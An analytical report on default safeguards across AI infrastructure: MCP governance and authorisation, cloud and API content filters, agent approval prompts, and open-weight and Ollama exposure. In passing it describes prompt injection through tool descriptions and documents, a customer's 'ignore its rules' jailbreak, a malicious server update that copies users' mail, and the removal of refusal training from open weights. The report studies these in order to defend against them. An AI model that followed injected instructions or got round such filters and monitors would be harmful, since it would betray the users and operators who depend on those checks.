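Google's ownership of several gates also raises a competition problem. When Dickson (2024) announced Chrome's plans for another authority, Entrust, in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, a reader asked whether Gmail would also drop the certificates Entrust issued for company logos in email. Google could in principle write rules in one market that hurt its rivals in another. The P-256 deadline is evidence that it has not done so, since Google's own authority has the most certificates to move. But a large company can absorb a sudden expense that might ruin a small authority.

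Relying on a few gatekeepers and suppliers also creates single points of failure. If Chrome wrongly rejected a major authority, Chrome users would see warnings on the sites of that authority's customers worldwide. Hurst found that WE1, a single intermediate certificate at Google's authority, had issued 65% of the certificates affected by the P-256 rule, or about 15% of all unexpired certificates. A mistake in replacing WE1 could therefore disrupt a large part of the web. Each time browsers remove an authority, its customers move to the remaining ones, which may concentrate the market further.

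Google has some answers to these objections. It states in its policy that it selects authorities using public, verified information and that no single company, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. It also publishes ideas for future rules before they become binding, and can grant extra time case by case. Root Causes reports that Google has already moved the deadline for ending machine-identity certificates from June 2026 to March 2027. The policy also does not apply to private authorities.

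These answers work well for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, whose failures were on the public record, but less well for P-256, because outsiders can't examine the reason for the deadline. Secrecy may be justified if the details would help attackers, but authorities and site owners then have to trust that the rule is needed.

### The IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation

If AI agents someday refuse tools that nobody has verified, whoever writes MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, will help decide what counts as verified. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. Bucknall and colleagues compare the foundation's governance with that of the IETF, which standardised TLS and ACME.

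| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Anyone; there is no membership | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but companies pay for seats at the foundation |
| Who chooses the leaders? | A committee with ten members drawn at random from active participants | Eight top-tier companies each appoint one board member; the next tier shares one seat |
| How long do leaders serve? | Mostly two years | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
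| Can participants remove them? | Yes; 20 can petition for a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority | No |

The eight companies are Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have held all the top-tier seats since the foundation's launch, and its charter allows no more than eight. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including a higher cap. The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues found no such cap at two other software foundations it hosts, the PyTorch Foundation and CNCF.

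The IETF's openness is limited in practice. Companies pay employees to take part full time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019. Critics also say its confrontational manner keeps non-profit groups away. Still, a participant who thinks its leaders are serving their employers has a formal way to remove them, and MCP's contributors do not.

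Bucknall and colleagues found no sign, apart from the three-year vetoes, that the foundation's structure is temporary. They make this point in reply to the argument that a fast-growing protocol needs a small group with a coherent plan. Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is governed. The right to copy the code and start a rival protocol, another defence of the structure, is of little use to unhappy developers when the companies that might back a rival already support MCP.

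Concentrated control could also make MCP safer, since a small group can impose a protection that a large one would debate for years. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that anyone has abused the power. They worry that the same leaders could block a protection that conflicted with their employers' interests, and that other contributors would have no vote to overrule them.

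## Default safeguards in model APIs and cloud platforms

Model suppliers refuse service to few deployers. Most deployers start with the supplier's default settings for new accounts, which in late 2026 differ widely between suppliers. Microsoft filters hateful, violent and sexual content in OpenAI's text models by default. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, but customers must set up a filter for such content themselves. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for newer models.

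### What a new account starts with

The first table covers models bought directly from their developers. Its sources are OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, both as of November 2026, and Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 2026. The second table covers cloud platforms and uses Microsoft's default policies as of June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as of November 2026, and Google's *Safety and content filters*, which is undated. Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud.

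The words after each semicolon show what a customer needs in order to change the default. "Fixed" means customers can't switch the safeguard off. A dash means the answer isn't clear from these guides, so the safeguard may still exist.

| Safeguard | OpenAI API | Anthropic API, strongest models | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | On; fixed | On; fixed | On; fixed |
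| Input and output filters | Biology and cybersecurity checks on; fixed. General moderation off; a setting | Misuse classifiers on; fixed | Blocks on the gravest harms on; fixed. Other filters off; a setting |
| Prompt-injection screening | – | – | Jailbreak filter off; a setting |
| Abuse monitoring | On; fixed | On; fixed | – |
| Logs kept by the supplier | On, up to 30 days; an application | On, at least 30 days; an application | – |
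| Protection of minors | Scans for child-abuse images on; fixed | – | Blocks on content endangering children on; fixed |

| Safeguard | Azure, OpenAI's models | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | On; fixed | On; fixed | On; fixed |
| Input and output filters | On; a setting to adjust, an application to remove | Off; a setting | Sensitive personal data filter on; fixed. Other filters off; a setting |
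| Prompt-injection screening | On for users' messages only; a setting | Off; a setting | – |
| Abuse monitoring | – | On; fixed | – |
| Logs kept by the supplier | – | On for some models, up to 30 days; an application | – |
| Protection of minors | On, within the sexual-content filter | Scans for child-abuse images on; fixed | Child-abuse filter on; fixed |

Refusal training comes with the model wherever a deployer buys it, but AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* warns that this training varies even between versions of one model. Specialists can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for less restricted access. Anthropic's column covers only the models it considers a substantial step up in ability, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Customers keep their existing retention settings for its other models.

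The protections for minors look for abuse material, so the furniture shop can't use them to find out whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a log-in but doesn't require one, and a log-in doesn't prove age either.

Suppliers keep logs mainly to detect misuse, so a deployer needs its own logs to investigate complaints. OpenAI's Responses interface stores answers for 30 days unless the deployer opts out, while its Chat Completions interface normally doesn't store them. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* advises customers of Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, to keep logs of their activity for at least 30 days.

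### What OpenAI does automatically

OpenAI sorts requests by risk and acts mainly on suspicious requests about biology or chemistry. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It may also hold back an answer while it runs another check, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

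OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, sending an anonymous code for each end user so that it can block one person instead of the whole account. Suppose a vendor serves 12,000 shops through one OpenAI account and omits the codes. If a few customers of one shop keep misusing the chatbot, all 12,000 shops could lose it. Even a vendor whose shops sell only sofas therefore has a good reason to send the codes, provided its programmers know about them.

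General moderation, OpenAI's free scoring service, is off until the deployer requests it, and turning it on does not change how the model answers. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word, the scores arrive after the answer is complete, when the customer may already have read it. OpenAI advises against automatically blocking content based on the scores, partly because a polite refusal that mentions something harmful can be flagged. Sending every deployer the scores would therefore not be enough to make this service a good default.

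### Why newer Gemini models start with filters off

In July 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of being harmful unless a developer chose another level. By November 2025, the default for its newer stable models was "Block none". As of October 2026, the default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. On Google Cloud, "Off" also removes the risk scores that a deployer could otherwise use for its own rules.

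A vendor that had never set a filter level may therefore have lost its filters by upgrading to a newer model. The change did not affect Google's built-in protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which developers can't disable.

Google attributes the change to "the model's inherent safety" and says the model's normal behaviour suits most uses. This is plausible, since a filter adds little if the model already declines nearly everything the filter would catch. But Google's cloud guide warns that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. These guides don't give the figures that would be useful here, namely how much harmful content the filters catch after the model's own refusals and how many harmless answers they block.

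The cloud guide also gives two different defaults. Its main explanation lists "Off", but its instructions for sending requests directly still list the old medium level. A careful programmer who read only those instructions would reasonably think that a filter was running.

Even a filter that the deployer turns on can behave differently in Google's two products. The Gemini API blocks content based only on how likely it is to be harmful, so it may block "The robot punched me" but allow "The robot slashed me up". By default, Google Cloud's API also takes severity into account. Google doesn't update these filters for models it has already released, so a deployer that keeps an old model also keeps its old filter.

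### Gaps in Microsoft's filters

Of the three clouds, Microsoft's has the most protective default for ordinary offensive content. It checks both users' prompts and the responses of OpenAI's models, and blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above. It also screens prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make the model break its rules. Customers can adjust the filters, but in December 2025 Microsoft allowed only "managed customers" to apply for full control and was not accepting new ones.

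The filters still have gaps. Microsoft specifically trained and tested the four main ones in eight languages, including English, German and Chinese. They are also on by default for other languages, such as Polish, but may work less well. Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, a defence against instructions hidden in documents, but leaves it off by default. Spotlighting marks a document's text as less trustworthy than the user's message. It encodes the document in base64, which makes it about a third longer and so increases the cost of processing it.

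For many other companies' models, protection can depend on how deployers connect to the model. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers an older version of its portal, describes a medium filter that deployers can turn off with a switch. If they call the same model through a different API, they get no filter unless they add one. Microsoft may also charge separately for the filter, and when the filter blocks a request, it bills for both the check and the model.

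### One model, several sellers

A deployer can buy an OpenAI model from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon and get different safeguards from each. OpenAI offers moderation scores on request. Microsoft supplies its own filters, and agentgateway, which makes a tool for routing requests to models, notes that OpenAI's built-in moderation option does not exist on Azure. Amazon has filters for harmful content and prompt attacks, but the customer has to configure a guardrail before using it with a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

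The sellers also monitor use differently. OpenAI creates abuse logs for all direct use by default. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only requests that its classifiers have flagged and doesn't share them with OpenAI, which confirms that it doesn't receive customers' content from Bedrock under the ordinary retention settings. This is good for privacy, but someone who splits a suspicious series of questions between two products, one built on each service, may look harmless to both companies.

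Anthropic applies its rules for its strongest models on every platform. On Bedrock, a new account can't use Claude Fable 5 until the customer allows AWS to store and review its requests, according to AWS's *Data retention*. When the model launched in June, customers instead had to select a mode that allowed sharing with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) described how a company could forbid retention across all its accounts. Under such a ban, Bedrock blocks Fable 5 rather than running it without the safeguard.

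Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and Anthropic's safety systems flag content. Some customers object to having a second company handle their data. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant who said a large Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. By November, Anthropic was storing flagged content on Azure for the models hosted there, but its Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

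It is less clear whether Microsoft's filters also check Claude. Microsoft says that default safety covers all Foundry models except audio ones, but it doesn't name Claude, and Anthropic's guide mentions only Anthropic's safety systems. Each company could assume that the other is filtering insults or threats. The deployer can test whether Microsoft's filters are active by sending Claude a message they should block and checking for Microsoft's filter error. Microsoft recommends this test for OpenAI's models.

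Several layers can also block the same request, which makes it hard to trace why a request was wrongly blocked. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a developer complained that Gemini still blocked his fiction writing after he had turned off every filter he could find. AWS lists the model's training, the developer's policies and the cloud's own protections as separate sources of refusals. A deployer that doesn't know which one caused a refusal may switch off a useful filter without solving the problem.

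### The furniture shop's chatbot on Azure and Bedrock

Suppose two vendors build identical chatbots for furniture shops on the same OpenAI model, one through Azure and the other through Bedrock, and neither changes any safety settings.

| Event | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| A customer threatens to kill the staff | The filter probably blocks the message | The model decides how to respond |
| A customer tells the bot to ignore its rules and refund a sofa | Jailbreak screening may block the message | Only the model's training protects the shop |
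| A supplier's delivery note contains a hidden instruction | No default screening of documents | No default screening of documents |
| The bot reveals another customer's address | No default filter for this | No default filter for this |
| The bot pays a refund that nobody approved | No default limit | No default limit |

The Azure chatbot has more protection against offensive or manipulative customers, but Azure returns an error when it blocks a message. If the vendor's software doesn't handle that error, the chatbot may appear to the customer to have stopped working. On Bedrock, AWS may store the threatening message for checks after the event and later contact the vendor.

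Neither platform addresses the events most likely to cost the shop money or violate its customers' privacy. To prevent them, the vendor has to limit refunds and control which records the bot can open. On Bedrock, it could also add a filter for personal information. Google Cloud's fixed filter for sensitive personal data might catch some leaks, but the vendor would have to test whether it covers delivery addresses.

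Azure's defaults may also interfere with ordinary business. Rehman (2025) asked Microsoft for help because a live customer-service bot could not process valid customer information. A Microsoft moderator blamed the medium-severity filters and suggested a custom filter. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the default text filters have no category for personal information. The case still shows why a vendor should test a filter on its own customers' messages.

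### What suppliers gain and lose

The fixed safeguards mostly cover harms that could also seriously hurt the supplier. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI explains that the law requires it to report apparent child-abuse material, so it keeps flagged images even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't store. A model that helped someone make a weapon would also damage its developer's reputation, no matter which company had deployed it.

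Suppliers have less reason to impose filters for insults or leaked addresses, since those harms fall mainly on the deployer's customers. This is the weak incentive that Anderson and Moore described. AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for the content they and their users generate. Microsoft is a partial exception because it describes its general filters as "a responsible experience by default", although its terms also make customers responsible for following its code of conduct.

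Suppliers have to weigh these benefits against delay, cost and lost sales. Azure's filters run while the model is producing its answer, and OpenAI's additional checks can delay an answer. False refusals are a particular problem for customers with sensitive work. AWS's examples are police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes about a crisis, and moderators reviewing reported posts.

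Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 shows how competition can weaken a safeguard. Anthropic said in an August risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The following week, OpenAI announced a way to look for patterns across requests without keeping customers' data itself.

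OpenAI's system examines content in storage that the customer controls and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. For example, it might connect a question about a weakness in a company's software with a later question about remote access. OpenAI's staff don't see either question unless the customer shares it. This may preserve most of the protection with less loss of privacy, but customers have to set up the storage and meet other technical requirements.

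Anthropic soon relaxed its own rule. In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic would introduce a similar system and meanwhile let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still keeps data for 30 days by default and offers the exception mainly for customers' internal applications. Anthropic cited customer feedback. OpenAI's offer probably strengthened those customers' position, but the timing alone doesn't show how much.

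Requiring customers to apply for an opt-out suits a safeguard meant to reach small deployers, because most of them will keep the default. Large companies have lawyers and account managers to negotiate an exception. Opting out may also bring extra duties. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its ordinary abuse logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for any moderation or reporting the law requires.

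### Should deployers choose for themselves?

Deployers know things that their suppliers don't. Google gives the example of a video game whose dialogue may need more violent language than other products. Microsoft goes further in its guide to setting up protections for AI agents, arguing that each agent has its own purpose and that safeguards should be tailored to each one, "not applied as a single default". Forrester objects that Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable risk for companies around the world without real public oversight. A developer's safeguards also can't account for a particular company's rules, so Forrester advises businesses to add their own safeguards.

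These are good arguments for letting deployers change a setting, but weaker ones for turning it off by default. The furniture shop's owner may not know a filter exists, and a wrong refusal is easier to notice than a missing protection, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's access lists.

This difference affects which default leaves more deployers with an unsuitable setting. Let q be the share of deployers for whom a filter is suitable. Let u be the share of the others who remove it if it starts on, and v the share of suitable deployers who add it if it starts off. Starting with the filter on leaves fewer wrong settings when

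q(1 − v) > (1 − q)(1 − u).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the filter suits 600 of 1,000 deployers. If it is on by default, 60% of the other 400 would turn it off, and if it is off by default, only 10% of the 600 would turn it on. Then 160 deployers end up with the wrong setting when the filter is on by default, compared with 540 when it is off. At these rates, on is the better default whenever the filter suits more than about 31% of deployers. If opting out is so difficult that only 10% do it, the threshold rises to 50%. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which would be wrong if a filter might block someone seeking help in a crisis.

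Suppliers can reduce the conflict by asking deployers a few questions before choosing the settings. Microsoft offers a guide for agents that selects protections based on answers about the agent's users, data and tools. But the deployer has to create the agent before opening the guide. If Microsoft asked the questions during registration, it would also reach people who never look for safety settings.

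Larger customers can set defaults for their own staff. Since April 2026, Amazon has let an organisation impose one guardrail on every model request from its accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Individual teams can add stricter rules, which Bedrock enforces along with the organisation's guardrail. Microsoft lets administrators require minimum protections across a subscription. The shop has no such administrator, but its chatbot vendor probably does. A single policy set by the vendor could protect every shop whose bot runs in the vendor's accounts.

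## Default safeguards in agent protocols, frameworks and open-weight models

A policy in a cloud account covers only what passes through that account. It can't make an outside tool require a login, and it doesn't apply to a model that the deployer runs on its own machine. The defaults for tools come mostly from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the software around it, while those for a self-hosted model come from whoever packaged it and from the program that runs it.

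### Who makes each part of MCP

Without a common protocol, connecting five AI applications to ten tools could take 50 pieces of software, one for each pair. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one piece, for a total of 15. The tool's piece is a small program called a server, which lists the tool's functions for agents and carries out their requests. The furniture shop's chatbot vendor might write its own server for looking up orders and use a payment company's server for refunds.

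| Part | Who makes it | What they can set |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Two lead maintainers and six core maintainers, with proposals from outsiders | What servers and applications must, should or may do |
| Software kits | The MCP project | What happens when a programmer adds no protection |
| Applications | Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and many smaller developers | Whether a person approves a tool or an action |
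| Servers | Businesses, hobbyists and, increasingly, AI coding agents | Logins, and what each tool may do |
| Registries | The MCP project and companies such as Smithery | Which servers to list, and how to check them |

By February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch, there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. But the server figure is an unfiltered count from Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which kept only 19,388 of 73,338 candidates after removing duplicates, projects that nobody had starred on GitHub, and entries that were not servers or did not clearly describe their tools.

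Those servers offered 177,436 tools. Servers from established companies provided about 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein could trace. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July revision, reports almost half a billion downloads a month for the four main software kits. Automated tests inflate such counts, so the number of developers must be far smaller.

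### Why security may be harder to add later

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues argued that security left optional in a protocol's early years becomes difficult to add later. Once thousands of servers and applications use one version, a safer version helps little until both ends of a connection support it. Meanwhile, maintainers keep the old version working, so attackers can still exploit its weaknesses. Users may also compare the safer version with the less demanding one they already have, and reject a burden they would have accepted at the start.

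The internet's early history fits this account. Its designers built it for a small group of academics who trusted one another, and did not prioritize security. In November 1988 a student released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. By then the insecure protocols were well established, and encryption took decades to spread. MCP also began in a trusted setting, since its first servers mostly ran on the user's own computer.

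Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that MCP already has one. Security also spread slowly in all of their examples. Chrome's cookie default, by contrast, reached all Chrome users within six months because Google could change software that people were already updating. If a few applications and development kits dominate MCP, their makers may be able to spread secure defaults just as quickly.

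MCP's July 2026 revision is some evidence that the protocol is not yet hard to change. The maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier connections relied on, even though some developers had to rewrite their software. Cloudflare supported the new version from the first day. But the change made servers easier to run at scale, so companies benefited from doing the work. They may be less willing to do it for a safeguard that mainly protects other people's accounts.

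Some dangers also have no reliable fix that can be added later. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, and the agent may follow them even if both ends of the connection have authenticated each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with phishing, except that human gullibility changes little, while developers replace models every few months. An update may make an agent harder to fool or introduce a new weakness.

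### Optional authorisation and its replacement

Authorisation determines which applications may use a server, and on whose behalf. MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The history below draws on Bucknall and colleagues, on the MCP project's documents and on Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026).

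| Date | Rule for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement to check who is connecting |
| March 2025 | Authorisation is optional, but servers that offer it should follow OAuth and let applications register themselves |
| June 2025 | Servers that use it must check that an access pass was meant for them |
| November 2025 | A new registration method takes priority, and the old one remains as a fallback |
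| July 2026 | The project formally deprecates the old method, which still works |
| 28 July 2027 | Earliest date for a revision that removes the old method |

The old method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets any application register itself with a server. This is convenient when many applications have to work with many servers, because nobody has to register each application with each server by hand. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that it creates large numbers of anonymous applications, with no developer or company to hold responsible. With the new method, Client ID Metadata Documents, an application publishes a description of itself at a web address and the server fetches it. This links the application to a domain, much as a website certificate does.

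Zhou and colleagues found flaws in how about 115 of the 119 servers they fully tested (96.6%) handled the old registration method. In the worst cases, such flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. However, the tested servers were a small and unusual group. Using search engines that index internet-connected machines, the researchers identified 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised the old registration method. They could fully test only 119.

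The researchers selected the 119 servers because they used the old method, so the result doesn't cover servers that register applications in other ways. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected than average. The finding is strong evidence that developers often implement the old method badly, but it doesn't show that 96.6% of all MCP servers are insecure.

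Of the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the researchers examined closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a company's internal customer system that exposed more than 5,000 records, including names and home addresses. Its owner had left out the login by mistake, and because logins were optional, nothing prevented the error.

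Authorisation was still "OPTIONAL" in the November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), and remained so in the July 2026 revision, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login services. The reason is that a server on the user's own computer doesn't need the same login as one on the internet. The maintainers could still require a login for remote servers unless the owner explicitly declared them public. That rule would have protected the customer system without breaking the demonstrations.

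The project is deliberately retiring the old method slowly. Before July 2026, it had no formal policy on removing features, and changes could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Developers now get at least 12 months' notice. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) adds that the maintainers may decide on removal later than the earliest date. The notice period makes planning easier for businesses, but it also keeps a method that most tested servers handled badly available for at least a year.

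### Who should check a launch command?

When an application uses a Model Context Protocol tool on the same computer, it starts the tool's server by running a command from its settings. The protocol's official kits don't check that command. In April 2026 the security company OX Security announced that attackers could exploit this in any product that let outsiders influence those settings. It asked Anthropic to change the kits, but Anthropic declined and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

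Anthropic's position is that an application's settings are trusted, so the application's developer has to keep outsiders away from them. The Model Context Protocol project later clarified this in its security policy. A local server already runs with about the same privileges as the application that starts it. The project warns that the kits' local connection "is not a sandbox" (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach), so anyone who wants isolation has to add it.

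Since November 2025, the specification has required applications to get the user's consent before installing or running a local server, as Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes. According to Cantina's *MCP STDIO code execution risk*, the application must show the exact command and identify it as potentially dangerous. This protects careful users who see the warning, but it doesn't help when a product changes its settings in the background.

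OX Security argues that one change to the kits would have protected every product built on them. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten vulnerabilities in individual products, only three of them marked as patched. OX sells protection against such flaws, and its estimate of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper limit. Still, the small number of patches illustrates how slowly a problem disappears when each developer has to fix it separately.

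flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists four fixes the company proposed:

- start only servers that come with an approved description, and not arbitrary commands
- block high-risk programs by default
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include changing input
- require registries to list only servers with a description signed by a verified developer

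Bucknall and colleagues point out that the first option would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a description. The third option looks much less disruptive, because ordinary fixed commands would continue to work. It is also a true default, since a developer could still choose the risky setting. But it is technically difficult, because a kit receives a finished command and has no easy way to determine whether a programmer wrote it or a stranger supplied part of it.

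On responsibility, Anthropic is right that only the application's developer knows where a setting came from, but OX is also right that many developers will not check and that one team can reach all of them only through the kit.

### What registries check

Registries could catch some dangerous servers before anyone installs them. OX reports that nine of the eleven registries it tried accepted a malicious test entry. The official registry lets the community help with moderation, but its makers postponed scanning the code of listed servers. According to Stein, the official registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery's in February 2026, so stricter rules there would have covered few servers.

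Checking a server only when it is first listed isn't enough either. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial email server that behaved normally for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. To block such an update, a registry would have to scan every new version, and applications would have to refuse any that had not passed.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automatic scanning and certification, together with kits that warn users about unverified servers, similar to the combination of Let's Encrypt and browser warnings. This scheme can't start until there is an agreed way to verify a server. Model Context Protocol lists server identity in the scope of its Security Interest Group, where developers discuss threats to the protocol. Until most honest servers are verified, warnings would be too frequent to be useful.

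### Approval prompts in agent frameworks

Agents increasingly take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, instead of only reading. Stein estimates from downloads that tools for such actions rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It therefore matters more whether an agent framework or application asks for approval before acting. The table shows what happens under the default settings.

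| Software | Default |
|---|---|
| MCP's official kits, for local tools | No sandbox |
| Applications that follow the MCP specification | A person approves a new local server before it runs |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before August 2026 | A person approves actions |
| Claude Code on most non-enterprise plans, since August 2026 | An automated check approves or blocks actions |
| Agent builders from Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI | The customer has to add optional guardrails |

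The July revision of MCP also gives servers a simpler way to pause and ask the user a question. The database company Supabase plans to use it to ask for confirmation before an agent runs a query that would delete data. But a server's programmer has to add the question, so this safeguard is not on by default.

People often turn approval prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Businesses may be more cautious. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. Programmers who use a coding agent on their own files face different risks from companies that offer agents to customers,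 so neither figure can be used to estimate the other.

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in Anthropic's tests. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached them.

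Such a check can be an improvement even if it is less perceptive than an attentive person, partly because users sometimes turn the prompts off. Suppose users catch 50% of dangerous actions when they are asked, but turn the prompts off in 20% of sessions. They then catch only 40% overall, so an automated check that runs in every session does better if it catches more than that. This assumes that dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, which may be wrong if people turn the prompts off mainly for simple tasks.

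This comparison also leaves out a drawback of the change. A person reviewing an action may notice that it is harmless but not what they wanted. An automated check that doesn't know the furniture shop's policy may let through a refund of the wrong amount, because the refund isn't a dangerous command. The shop's vendor would still need a rule that sends large refunds to the owner.

Coding agents also influence defaults by writing many of the servers that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was involved in 69% of the AI-assisted servers overall. If that share held in February 2026, Claude Code helped write about 43% of that month's new servers (0.62 × 0.69). The true figure is uncertain because some tools label their work more clearly than others. Still, if a coding agent added a login to every remote server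 unless told otherwise, it could protect many servers whose developers never read the specification.

### Which safeguards travel with open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Refusal training changes those numbers, so every downloaded copy of the model includes the effects of that training. Most other safeguards in a commercial API are separate programs or services, so the download doesn't include them unless someone packages them with the model.

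| Safeguard | Does it travel with the weights? | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Weaken or remove it with further training |
| Standing instructions | Only if the publisher packages them with the model | Replace them |
| Input and output classifiers | No, though some are available as separate downloads | Leave them out |
| Abuse monitoring and account bans | No | Nothing, since there is no account |
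| Logs | No | Keep its own, or none |
| Licence terms | Yes, on paper | Break them, at some legal risk |

Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes much less computing power than training it, and people publish altered versions for download. A small business probably wouldn't remove refusals itself, but it might choose an altered model because a forum recommended it as more helpful. Refusal training is therefore a reasonable default for ordinary deployers but a weak barrier against someone determined to cause harm.

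Without monitoring, open-weight models are harder to protect against newly discovered attacks. An API company can add a check for every customer at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has the old version.

### Model servers left open to the internet

A program can lose a safe default when it is repackaged, as happened with Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. When installed directly, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer. Its official container image, a ready-made package for running the program on a server, accepts connections from any address if the user follows the standard instructions. Tutorials often tell people who installed Ollama directly to accept connections from any address too, so that their other devices can connect. Ollama has no built-in login, so unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can run the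 models at the owner's expense or delete them.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposed addresses on the first day | 10,473 |
| Exposed addresses on the last day | 16,059 |
| Different addresses over the year | 152,137 |
| Addresses seen on only one day | 26.4% |
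| Addresses seen on at least 180 days | 4.4% |
| Share of all exposure at the ten largest hosting providers | 46.69% |

The number of addresses found may not match the number of deployers, because one server may change its address several times and several servers may share one. Some exposed servers may be decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. The most common version was a 2024 release that a decoy might imitate, because it was the last one before the fix for a serious flaw. The scan also missed servers on unusual ports. Other programs for running models have different defaults, so these results don't apply to them directly.

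Xu and colleagues also checked how many servers installed fixes for five known flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded. These percentages understate upgrading among the servers that stayed online, because 30% to 65% of the outdated addresses had disappeared. But even if the highest upgrade rate coincided with the most disappearances, only about 8% of the remaining servers upgraded (2.90 ÷ 35).

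The share of servers without the fix for one flaw fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. A simple count of versions would therefore have greatly overstated how many owners installed the fix. A safer default in the next release of Ollama would probably spread in the same way, through new installations. Ollama's developers would also have to change the container image and its instructions, or the new default would not reach the people who need it most.

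Hosting companies could block Ollama's port from the internet unless a customer opened it, without waiting for anyone to upgrade. The ten largest providers host 46.69% of the exposure. If they all did this and 83% of customers kept the block, the same share that kept the Swiss electricity default, exposure would fall by roughly 39% under the formula for an intermediary's gain (0.467 × 0.83). The real gain might be smaller, because some customers opened the port on purpose to connect from elsewhere.

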